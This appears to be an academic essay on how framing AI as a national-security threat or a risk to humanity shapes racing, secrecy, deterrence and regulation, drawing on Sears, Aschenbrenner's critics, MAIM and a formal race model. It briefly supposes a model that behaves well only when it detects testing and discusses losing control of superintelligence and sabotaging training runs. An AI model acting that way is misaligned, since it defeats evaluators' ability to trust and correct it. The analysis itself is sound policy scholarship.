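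Sears's alternative, existential security, takes humankind as the referent object and its survival as the core value. Its means include mutual restraint and resilience, and its time frame covers several generations. It does not require a world government, since nation-states remain among the main actors alongside global institutions. It combines the existential threat of securitization with the lasting precaution of riskification.

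Sears completed a doctoral dissertation on the subject shortly before his death in 2023. In it he asked why great powers had agreed that some issues were existential threats requiring extraordinary action "but not others", in the words of Belfield's tribute, *Nathan Sears* (2023). He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for states' repeated failure to take extraordinary action for the security and survival of humankind. He studied atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons around 1970, and AI since 2014.

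Sears's central claim is that success depends on consensus among the great powers. No world authority can both declare a threat to humanity and act against it, so the most powerful states jointly decide what happens. In a separate paper, Sears proposed counting a state as a great power if it can destroy humanity. Belfield reports that only the United States, Russia and China met this definition. By that definition, consensus requires only three governments to agree, but any one of them can prevent it.

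Within each great power, two accounts of the danger compete. Humanity securitization presents the technology as the threat and joint control by states as the response, while national securitization presents a rival as the threat. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses Sears's theory to criticize Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for the United States to win the race to advanced AI. The essay associates national securitization with military force, deterrence and the balance of power. Sears named three variables that influence which account wins.

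One factor is how stable the distribution of power is. A ban freezes whatever lead a state has, so a rising state may see the ban as a way to hold it back, and a declining state may want the new technology to restore its position. Where nobody expects the ranking to change much, each side gives up less by accepting a ban.

The power and interests of domestic securitizing actors also matter. An army that expects a new weapon and a group of scientists who fear it may both seek the president's attention. The army usually has a budget, regular briefings and officials who will remain after the next election, while the scientists may have only their expertise and a few meetings.

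The remaining variable is what political leaders believe about threats. Sears's theory is essentially that macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear the rival more than the technology.

A leader's choice between building a dangerous technology and banning it can depend on how likely the rival is to cheat. Suppose a leader sees a 10 percent chance that the technology will destroy everyone if both sides build it, and thinks a ban would remove this danger. The leader also sees a 30 percent chance that the rival would cheat on the ban and dominate the world, which the leader considers half as bad as extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from the ban and 0.10 from building, so the leader builds. If inspections cut the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent, the expected loss from the ban falls to 0.05 and the leader prefers the ban. The technology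 is equally dangerous in both cases, so a campaign that only publicizes the danger may fail to persuade a leader who fears that the rival will cheat.

### Four ways to present a danger

The same technology can be presented as a threat or a risk, to either the nation or humanity. Each of these four framings tends to come with a different demand.

| | To protect the nation | To protect humanity |
|---|---|---|
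| Threat | Defeat or outpace the enemy, with weapons programs, export bans and secrecy | Stop the technology everywhere, with international control and action against anyone who continues |
| Risk | Make the country less vulnerable, with testing, reporting rules and protection of infrastructure | Take lasting precautions together, with common safety standards, joint research and mutual inspection |

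Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts on AI and found examples of all four. They classify the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the president and Congress, as a national threat text because it presents AI mainly as part of a contest with China. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also invoked national security, but mostly proposed ways to manage risks. They cite statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as examples of framing AI as a risk to humanity. The scientists called for an international governance regime to prevent catastrophe.

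Their example for humanity and threat is the 2023 statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They give it this label because it mentions extinction and ranks AI with nuclear war. The label is debatable because the statement is a single sentence that names no enemy, date or emergency measure. It also ranks AI with pandemics, which governments prepare for through routine public health work. By the criteria of grammar and political imperative, the statement is at least as close to riskification.

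A claim can also move between cells. Suppose most countries agree to halt a type of AI research because it endangers everyone, but one refuses. The others may then see that country as the threat and prepare sanctions or sabotage. They would still be speaking for humanity, but they would again have an enemy, and the holdout's citizens would probably see the pressure as an attack on their nation.

### When national measures protect everyone

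National security does not always work against the security of humanity. Buzan and Wæver distinguished positive from negative links between security claims, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply the distinction to AI. The link is positive when states agree on what the threat is and what it endangers, and negative when they treat one another as the threat.

A government that feared an AI-assisted biological attack on its own population could restrict AI models' biological abilities and require DNA screening. It would be acting for its own citizens, but it would also make people elsewhere safer. Many governments also share an interest in not losing their monopolies on force to terrorists or uncontrollable software.

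Where the linkage is negative, each state tries to gain a military advantage from AI, and the others see its gains as a danger. The pressure to keep up makes caution and international agreements harder. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that, in an extreme case, a state might attack a rival's data centers to stop it from getting an insurmountable lead.

Some measures fit neither description well. The United States could order AI companies to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that China cannot copy them. The purpose is competitive, but the same protections would keep the models from criminals and terrorists.

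A rough test of whose survival a measure protects is whether a government would be glad to see its rival adopt it. The government would probably welcome DNA screening in the rival country, since a virus released there could reach its own people, but it would not welcome a new military AI program. Tighter protection of the rival's model weights would make them harder for terrorists to steal, which the government would want, but also harder for its own spies to steal.

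Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the referent object matters less than how speakers frame the threat and which measures governments choose. Lewis-Jones (2025) reaches a related conclusion about nuclear weapons in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. He wants to put humanity's survival first, but thinks this will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national security. Both arguments qualify Sears's contrast between the two accounts. A government that thinks only of its own citizens can still treat the technology as the main threat, whereas the failure Sears describes depends on fear of the rival.

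Even when no rival is involved, however, national interest can lead a country to reject a safety measure that would benefit humanity. For example, a measure could cost a country $10 billion and prevent $100 billion of expected damage worldwide, with only 5 percent of that damage falling at home. The country would then be spending $10 billion to save itself $5 billion. Unless other countries share the cost or its government cares about foreigners, it will decline.

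### Objections to Sears's theory

Sears's explanation can become circular in the same way as an account that classifies framings by the policies that follow them. He attributes inaction to the victory of national securitization among the great powers. If a researcher then treats the inaction as proof of that victory, no case can contradict the theory. The claim about consensus has a similar weakness, because states reach some agreement by the act of signing a strong treaty.

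A defender of Sears could answer that researchers can observe his three variables before they know the outcome. Economic and military figures show whether the distribution of power is shifting, and minutes and private letters show what leaders feared during the talks. It would count against the theory if power was stable and leaders feared the technology more than one another, but they still did nothing. This answer works only if researchers also decide in advance what counts as success. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention qualifies, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons program ever. Agreement on a threat, action against it and actual safety can each occur without the others, so a theory of one may not explain the rest.

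Hobson and Corry (the same Olaf Corry who defined riskification) ask who would use power in humanity's name. In a response to Sears also titled *Existential security* (2023), they argue that "humanity" is not a neutral label for everyone alive. Empires have excluded some people from the category by calling them savages, and speaking of one endangered species can hide that some groups create far more of the danger than others and some are much more exposed to it. Whoever defines humanity's interests and chooses how to protect them gains great authority. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would exercise that authority within existing international hierarchies.

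Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. Because risk politics has no obvious end, emergency measures based on it can spread into every part of life, as in Bostrom's scheme for worldwide surveillance. Sears assumed that the logic of security would work the same way once humanity replaced the state as the thing being protected. Hobson and Corry doubt this, because the modern practice of security developed around sovereign states and their enemies, and habits formed in that setting may persist when the aim is to protect humanity.

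Sears shared some of this concern. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield quotes, he asked who defines humanity "and for what ends", and admitted that his own work had obscured differences between communities.

The danger Hobson and Corry describe depends on the measure taken. Inspecting a few large laboratories gives officials less power over ordinary people than monitoring everyone's conversations does. A treaty restricting the strongest states would limit the governments most able to dominate others, but those governments would have to agree to it and could write it to suit themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. It has probably made the world safer, but it also preserves the hierarchy Hobson and Corry have in mind.

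Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain the failure of securitization on behalf of humanity by how people think about time. Calling a technology a threat to humanity's survival implies that humanity's time may run out. Modern politics, in their view, assumes an indefinite future, and the system of sovereign states depends on that assumption. A speaker who securitizes on behalf of humanity therefore challenges the state system. Officials within the system tend to "eternalize" the danger, interpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this tendency in the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate debates of 1987 to 1992.

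If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, ending great-power rivalry would not be enough, because friendly governments would still have reasons to treat the danger as permanent and manageable. However, sovereign states were present in every case Sears examined, so their existence cannot by itself explain why great powers agreed on some dangers and not others. The theory better explains what kind of agreement states reach. The non-proliferation treaty, for instance, limits the number of nuclear powers and lets the existing ones keep their weapons indefinitely, which is close to what Uchaev and Kvartalnov mean by eternalizing.

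*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, gives a more practical reason for delay. When a dangerous technology is new, people disagree about whether it threatens everyone. By the time they agree, institutions have formed around it and it is hard to remove. The danger may also be small in any one year. With a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe, the chance over a four-year term of office is about 4 percent, while over a century it is about 63 percent. Each government can therefore reasonably expect to leave office before a catastrophe happens.

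*My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of that argument, considers whether it extends to AI. Many people think humanity has to get through the danger of advanced AI only once and would then be safe. The author doubts this, because making AI systems safe may be a long and uneven process, and a solution that works at first may later fail. Each more capable system could then seem to add only a small risk in return for a large profit. If the worst danger instead comes in one short period, leaders who postpone action may still be in office when the harm occurs, which gives them a selfish reason to act that nuclear weapons have seldom provided.

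## How national-security framing can lead to racing and secrecy

A government that sees advanced AI mainly as a weapon in a rival's hands has a reason to build it quickly, even if it also considers the technology dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for building it quickly in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length collection of essays from June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled people at most intellectual work, as soon as 2027, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them, soon afterwards. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny, but the strategic argument does not depend on the exact dates.

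Aschenbrenner's argument rests on four premises: superintelligence will decide the balance of power, China will join the contest, a long lead will leave time for safety, and only the state can protect and command the systems. Anyone who accepts all four has a strong reason to support a government project that moves fast and keeps its work secret.

### Superintelligence as a decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner reasons that superintelligence would be like having billions of automated scientists, who could do decades of military research in a few years. In *The free world must prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, he illustrates the value of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks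 a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Better sensors might find hidden submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might disable missiles on the ground, in which case even nuclear weapons would not protect the side that was behind.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes this premise, arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

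Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead accept the premise for the sake of argument and ask what else follows. If the first superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, an American project threatens China's survival as much as a Chinese project threatens America's. China would then have reason to attack American data centers before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid such an attack. China might fail to realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide the project, but huge data centers and their power supply are hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

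Spying makes the problem worse. If Chinese agents can copy the models, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, an attack becomes more attractive.

A lead is decisive only if abilities improve faster than rivals can copy them or respond. Such rapid improvement would also raise the risk of losing control, because researchers would have very little time to develop and check methods of control. A system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to its own makers if they lost control of it.

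A defender of Aschenbrenner could reply that attacking a nuclear-armed country is close to suicidal. Rendall and colleagues partly agree. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over research that looks harmless, and they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they expect this reluctance to weaken if a rival's systems are visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The danger of war would therefore grow with the evidence for Aschenbrenner's first premise.

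### A rival that may not stop

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese developers were behind but could catch up by building more data centers and stealing American algorithms. Over the previous decade, he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He considered an AI treaty unrealistic. The superpowers could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. An AI treaty would be riskier if a lead of a few months is decisive, because a country could gain that lead by cheating.

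On this reasoning, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma. Each side would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, because even the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Each side therefore races only if it expects the other to.

In the paper's model, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose that a state racing alone gets 2 and a state holding back alone gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, but that would make restraint the best choice in every case, which contradicts the paper's text.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so inspections could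 be far from perfect and still make restraint the better choice.

However, the result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, because the rival could then dictate terms, restraint is worth 60*p* − 50, and the required confidence rises to 51/59, or about 86 percent. Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, so the higher figure may fit their premises better. A greater chance that mutual racing ends in disaster would lower the required confidence again.

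Much therefore depends on inspection. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers that satellites can see and that civilian work does not require. Inspectors could then check them without learning many military secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to eventually improve enough for people to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. A treaty might then delay the problem for years without solving it permanently. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

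Another objection is that the race may not exist yet. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners. In later work that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

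This objection does not refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he predicted that China would begin an all-out effort once its leaders understood what was at stake, not that it had already begun one. But an American program openly aimed at dominance would be one of the things most likely to convince them of the stakes, so acting on the forecast could help make it true.

### What a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner accepts that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people, and he uses this as an argument for speed. He argues that a country two months ahead would have no margin for caution, while one two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from making systems more capable to making them safe. In his account, the United States would offer China a deal once American victory was certain. China would accept safety rules and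 give up its own project in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference.

This works only if the lead lasts long enough to be useful. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Aschenbrenner could blame laboratories' failure to guard their secrets, but competitors also learn from published research and make their own discoveries, which better security would not prevent.

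The country in the lead must also be willing to use the time its lead provides. Futerman argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that a government that has justified a project as a matter of national survival will struggle to pause it. During the Cold War, American officials worried about a nonexistent "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Leaders who misjudge their position like this may never notice that they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has sought dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

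His defenders reasonably reply that stopping is even harder without a lead, because if two hostile projects are level, neither can safely pause alone. The disagreement is then about how long the control problem would take to solve and whether a treaty is possible. A two-year lead would be extremely valuable if the problem took six extra months to solve, but if it took twenty years, the lead would only determine which country has the accident.

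### State control and its dangers

Aschenbrenner's last premise is that companies cannot be trusted with superintelligence. In *The Project*, a later essay in *Situational Awareness*, he argues that no start-up can withstand a determined foreign intelligence service. The government would have to vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in secure facilities and limit their freedom to leave. He also thinks it would be absurd for a chief executive to command the most powerful weapon in existence. Competing companies might rush for commercial reasons, whereas a merged project could decide to slow down. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation might change every week.

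The point about theft is persuasive, but it doesn't fully support Aschenbrenner's conclusion. Futerman notes that governments can improve cybersecurity and restrict the spread of model weights through ordinary politics. A law could require companies to guard their models closely without committing the state to build superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman's main worry about state control is that a small group that controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies could also overpower its opponents at home. A race would make this more likely, because the project would proceed quickly, in secret and without public input. The United States could lose its own democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival.

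Aschenbrenner relies on the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders as safeguards. He writes that these have lasted for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. However, he warns that a dictator with an obedient robotic army would not have to fear a coup or popular revolt. Such an army would also remove the check that human soldiers provide in a democracy, so the old safeguards might not still work.

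### Deterrence by sabotage

National-security reasoning does not always lead to a crash program. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat AI as a matter of national survival but reject a government project to monopolize it. They argue that satellites would easily spot the project's data centers, and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to dominate it or to lose control of a dangerous system. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want AI's hazardous capabilities and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped.

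The alternative Hendrycks and colleagues propose is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on nuclear deterrence. Any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly corrupting a training run and, in the extreme case, by bombing a data center. This expectation is meant to deter every state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this position. They propose making it more stable by agreeing on how escalation would proceed, putting data centers far from cities, and giving rivals some view of what happens inside them.

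This argument gives each state a selfish reason to care about accidents abroad, because a rival's loss of control would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues also recognize that a race distorts judgment. They fear that officials might accept a risk of losing control above 10 percent to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with a limit more than 30,000 times lower, the three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

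Deterrence works only if states can recognize a forbidden project and stop it. AI systems improve gradually, without a distinct event like a missile launch, and the same data center can serve hospitals one week and a military program the next. Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not succeed and that bombing a nuclear-armed state could start a war. Secrecy would make both problems worse, because a government that could not see into its rival's laboratories would have to act on guesses about the worst case. MAIM therefore depends on states being able to see each other's projects, while Aschenbrenner's locked-down project would hide them, although both proposals start from national security.

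### From a named rival to a closed program

Aschenbrenner describes a government project as inevitable and calls his main claim descriptive. Futerman thinks the essays help bring about the world Aschenbrenner predicts, just as a securitizing move can create an emergency. Futerman counted words in the essays to show where Aschenbrenner locates the threat. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three refer to the race with China. Word counts are weak evidence, because Aschenbrenner also discusses loss of control in other terms, but these counts fit his stated priorities.

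Three months of extra safety testing costs a company three months of sales. Once officials have named a rival, the delay also gives that rival three months to catch up, so a person who asks for more tests seems to be putting the country at risk.

This makes regulation hard to defend. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win. For example, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law. Abiri disputes three assumptions behind the belief: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers substantially, and that speed adds more to security than oversight does. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. On the third, he warns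 that fewer safeguards would make it easier for terrorists to get help with biological weapons.

His case on the second assumption is less certain than his case on the third. Much of the research on whether regulation encourages innovation concerns environmental rules, and a compulsory three-month test would delay a product by three months. But the benefits of a test can outweigh the delay, and the Regulation Sacrifice rules out weighing the two by treating every month as decisive.

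Officials next restrict information. A report on why a safety method failed could help a rival as well as colleagues, so officials have reason to classify it. Outside scientists then cannot check the project's claims or advise worried insiders. Officials also decide who gets a clearance, and they may prefer advisers who share the project's goal. Futerman points to the atomic scientists who lost influence after they called for international control. Experts who keep their access have reason to stay quiet, because they could lose it by protesting openly.

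By this stage slowing down is difficult even with a comfortable lead. The public has heard for years that the rival is close, and the evidence to the contrary may be secret. Thousands of careers and a large budget also depend on continuing. To use the lead for safety, leaders would have to weaken the sense of emergency that justified the program's funding.

None of these steps is automatic, and commercial competition can produce the first few without any talk of national security. Rendall and colleagues observe that American and Chinese AI work is not yet as secret as the nuclear arms race was, and that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, also finds that these looser controls and various commercial deals depart from the security response he expected, and it rates his predictions about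 computing and energy as more convincing than those about politics. So far, officials have adopted the language of a race more fully than the measures he expected to follow.

### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how rivalry can reduce safety even when every team wants to avoid disaster. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

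A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so a team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But lowering safety also makes disaster more likely if the team wins. Its chance of winning is 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the expected gain and loss are equal, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). This formula applies when *μ* is less than *en*. Otherwise, every team chooses complete safety.

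If two teams have *μ* = 0.8 and enmity is at its highest, *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.8/2 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Neither team gains by changing its safety level. Lowering it by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.0125, which would add 0.0125 × 0.4 = 0.005 to its expected payoff, but the added danger would subtract 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 percent. At an enmity of 0.4 or less, both teams take every precaution.

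The result also depends on what the teams know. The paper's formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster for the same two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 73% | 64% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 73% | 49% |

Armstrong and colleagues stress that more information makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance does. A secret project still knows its own capability, so secrecy does not create complete ignorance. It moves the teams from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, which makes no difference at high enmity and increases the danger at low enmity. Secrecy can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 19 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 23 percent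 if it knows both.

The model also supports part of Aschenbrenner's case for a lead. When both teams' capabilities are known, a leader ahead by Δ can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* before the second team finds it worthwhile to undercut it. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 at the highest enmity and 0.6 at half that enmity. A longer lead therefore allows more safety, as he says, but the gain is smaller when enmity is higher.

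Presenting AI as a national threat raises enmity (*e*) because it makes a rival's victory seem as bad as a catastrophe. A national project may also reduce the number of competitors (*n*) by merging companies, which lowers the risk. With no information, the chance of disaster depends on *e* times *n*. Five companies with an enmity of 0.3 have a 47 percent chance of disaster. Merging them into two national projects would remove the danger if enmity stayed at 0.3, but if it rose to 1, the chance would increase to 60 percent.

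Presenting AI as a threat to humanity lowers enmity (*e*), which is how bad a rival's success seems compared with a disaster. Leaders who come to believe that a disaster would kill everyone should find losing to a rival less terrible by comparison.

Under a risk framing, the law could set a minimum for *s* directly. If a rule holds both teams to 0.9, the chance of disaster is 10 percent and each still has an even chance of winning. Even a law that binds only one team would help. With *μ* = 0.8, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the other team's best response is a safety level of about 0.72. The regulated team wins only about 30 percent of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 60 to about 23 percent. The regulated team's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.27, because its rival has less need to reduce safety. This contradicts the Regulation Sacrifice, at least within the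 model.

These percentages follow from an arbitrary choice of *μ* and are not forecasts. In the model, every team has the same enmity and precautions always slow a team down, although some real precautions, such as guarding an AI system against theft, may protect a lead. Teams in the model cannot inspect one another, sign a treaty or decide not to build the system. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as an example of that attitude.

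Teams in the model cannot attack each other either, but players can in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018 about the future of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) gathers lessons from three senior facilitators of the game. According to Katzke and Futerman, players who are behind regularly turn to direct military conflict. The designers wrote the rules and wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so how often players attack is a poor guide to how likely such attacks are in reality.

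A state that is behind "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks" if no existing treaty guarantees its autonomy after the leader succeeds. That treaty would have to be in place before the leader was close to finishing, but Aschenbrenner would offer his deal only once American victory was clear.

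## How risk framing can lead to restraint, and how it can fail

Suppose a laboratory discovers that its newest AI model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. An official who sees this as a fault that any developer's model might have, rather than as a secret to keep from a rival, would want to share the discovery even with Chinese developers, because an accident in Shanghai could also harm people in Chicago.

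### From a hazard to a routine duty

When a danger is described without an enemy, a government can often hand the problem to an existing agency. Without an emergency decree, a medicines regulator can demand evidence about software that recommends doses, and a transport regulator can do the same for a self-driving truck. General-purpose AI is harder to regulate this way because few agencies have authority over how a company trains a model, and a legislature may first have to grant it.

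The agency then turns precaution into duties by requiring developers to test a product before selling it, report accidents, leave a margin of safety and hold a license that the agency can withdraw. Companies include the cost in their budgets and the delay in their schedules, so asking for another month of tests becomes a normal part of an engineer's job.

American medicines law developed in this way. In 1937 a liquid drug made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs work.

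Aviation shows how rivals can share rules without losing face. Engineers design an airliner's structure to carry one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. Regulators also ask manufacturers to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is likely to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A country can adopt such a rule without admitting hostile intentions or accepting another country's leadership. The Soviet Union joined the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets common standards, in 1970, during the Cold War.

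Both industries had advantages that AI developers may lack. Passengers and patients are customers as well as possible victims, so a dangerous product loses sales. Regulators could learn from accidents because they happened often enough and were small enough for society to survive. Governments also didn't expect to gain global dominance by approving a drug six months early. The two cases show that lasting precaution can work, but they don't show that it would work where the military stakes are high.

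### Rules that arrive too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma behind technological lock-in: a technology is easiest to change while it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do. Oil companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s over the objections of some doctors, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

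The Collingridge dilemma is a particular problem for risk framing because regulators normally ask for evidence before they restrict anything. Under the precautionary principle they shouldn't wait for it, but the principle doesn't specify which of many unproven dangers to act on.

Countries trying to reach an agreement face a version of the same dilemma. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that uncertainty about a new technology and differences in states' material capacities make strong cooperation very difficult at first. These obstacles shrink with time, which should allow more ambitious agreements, but by then the technology is embedded in the economy. If that is right, there may be no good time to negotiate a strict treaty, and governments may keep whatever weak arrangement they made first.

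One way around the dilemma is to write a conditional rule before the evidence exists: if a technology turns out to be able to do X, its developers must have safeguard Y. People may accept such a rule while they still disagree about whether the technology will ever be able to do X. AI companies have tried this, with mixed results.

### A small risk every year

Some dangers never look urgent because they are unlikely to strike in any one year. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener used the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for the neglect of disasters so rare that people have little or no experience of them. In the tragedy of the commons, by contrast, herders can watch the grass disappear as they each add animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it.

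*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* applies the idea to nuclear deterrence. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but far more destructive. People alive today get most of the benefit, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. The next generation then faces the same choice and has the same reason to keep the weapons.

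If the yearly risk *p* is constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

An agency that reviews a hazard with a 1 percent yearly risk will find a 99 percent chance of a safe year at each annual review. After 50 years without a disaster, the risk for the next year is still 1 percent, though by then many people will take the record as proof of safety. To keep the risk over a century to 1 percent, the agency would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in 10,000.

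Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 1 percent and safety work cuts it by a twentieth each year. The yearly risks then add up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 over all future years, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 18 percent. If the risk stays constant, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. A rule that requires steady reductions in risk is therefore much safer in the long run than one that only forbids increases.

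Better estimates may not be enough to make people act. In surveys during the Cold War and more recently, many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues suggested in 1986 that people saw it as far in the future and beyond their control. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) blames psychological biases for similar neglect and compares nuclear war with asteroids, hundred-year floods and pandemics.

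### Thresholds under pressure

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. A law can keep the same name and inspectors while its threshold gets weaker.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) trace modern risk thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. The design target was far stricter, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. He also thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

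Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations use an alleged arms race with China, and talk of existential danger, to justify putting unproven systems into military use. If defeat would be catastrophic, a system that sometimes fails can look acceptable by comparison. They think this is self-defeating, because an adversary can exploit the failures.

Changes in vocabulary can hide a weaker safety threshold. Safety engineers call a system safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings. AI developers often use "safety" to mean that a model follows human intentions, so a company can report progress on safety without showing that its product meets any limit on harm. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the performance of an average person as the standard for military AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

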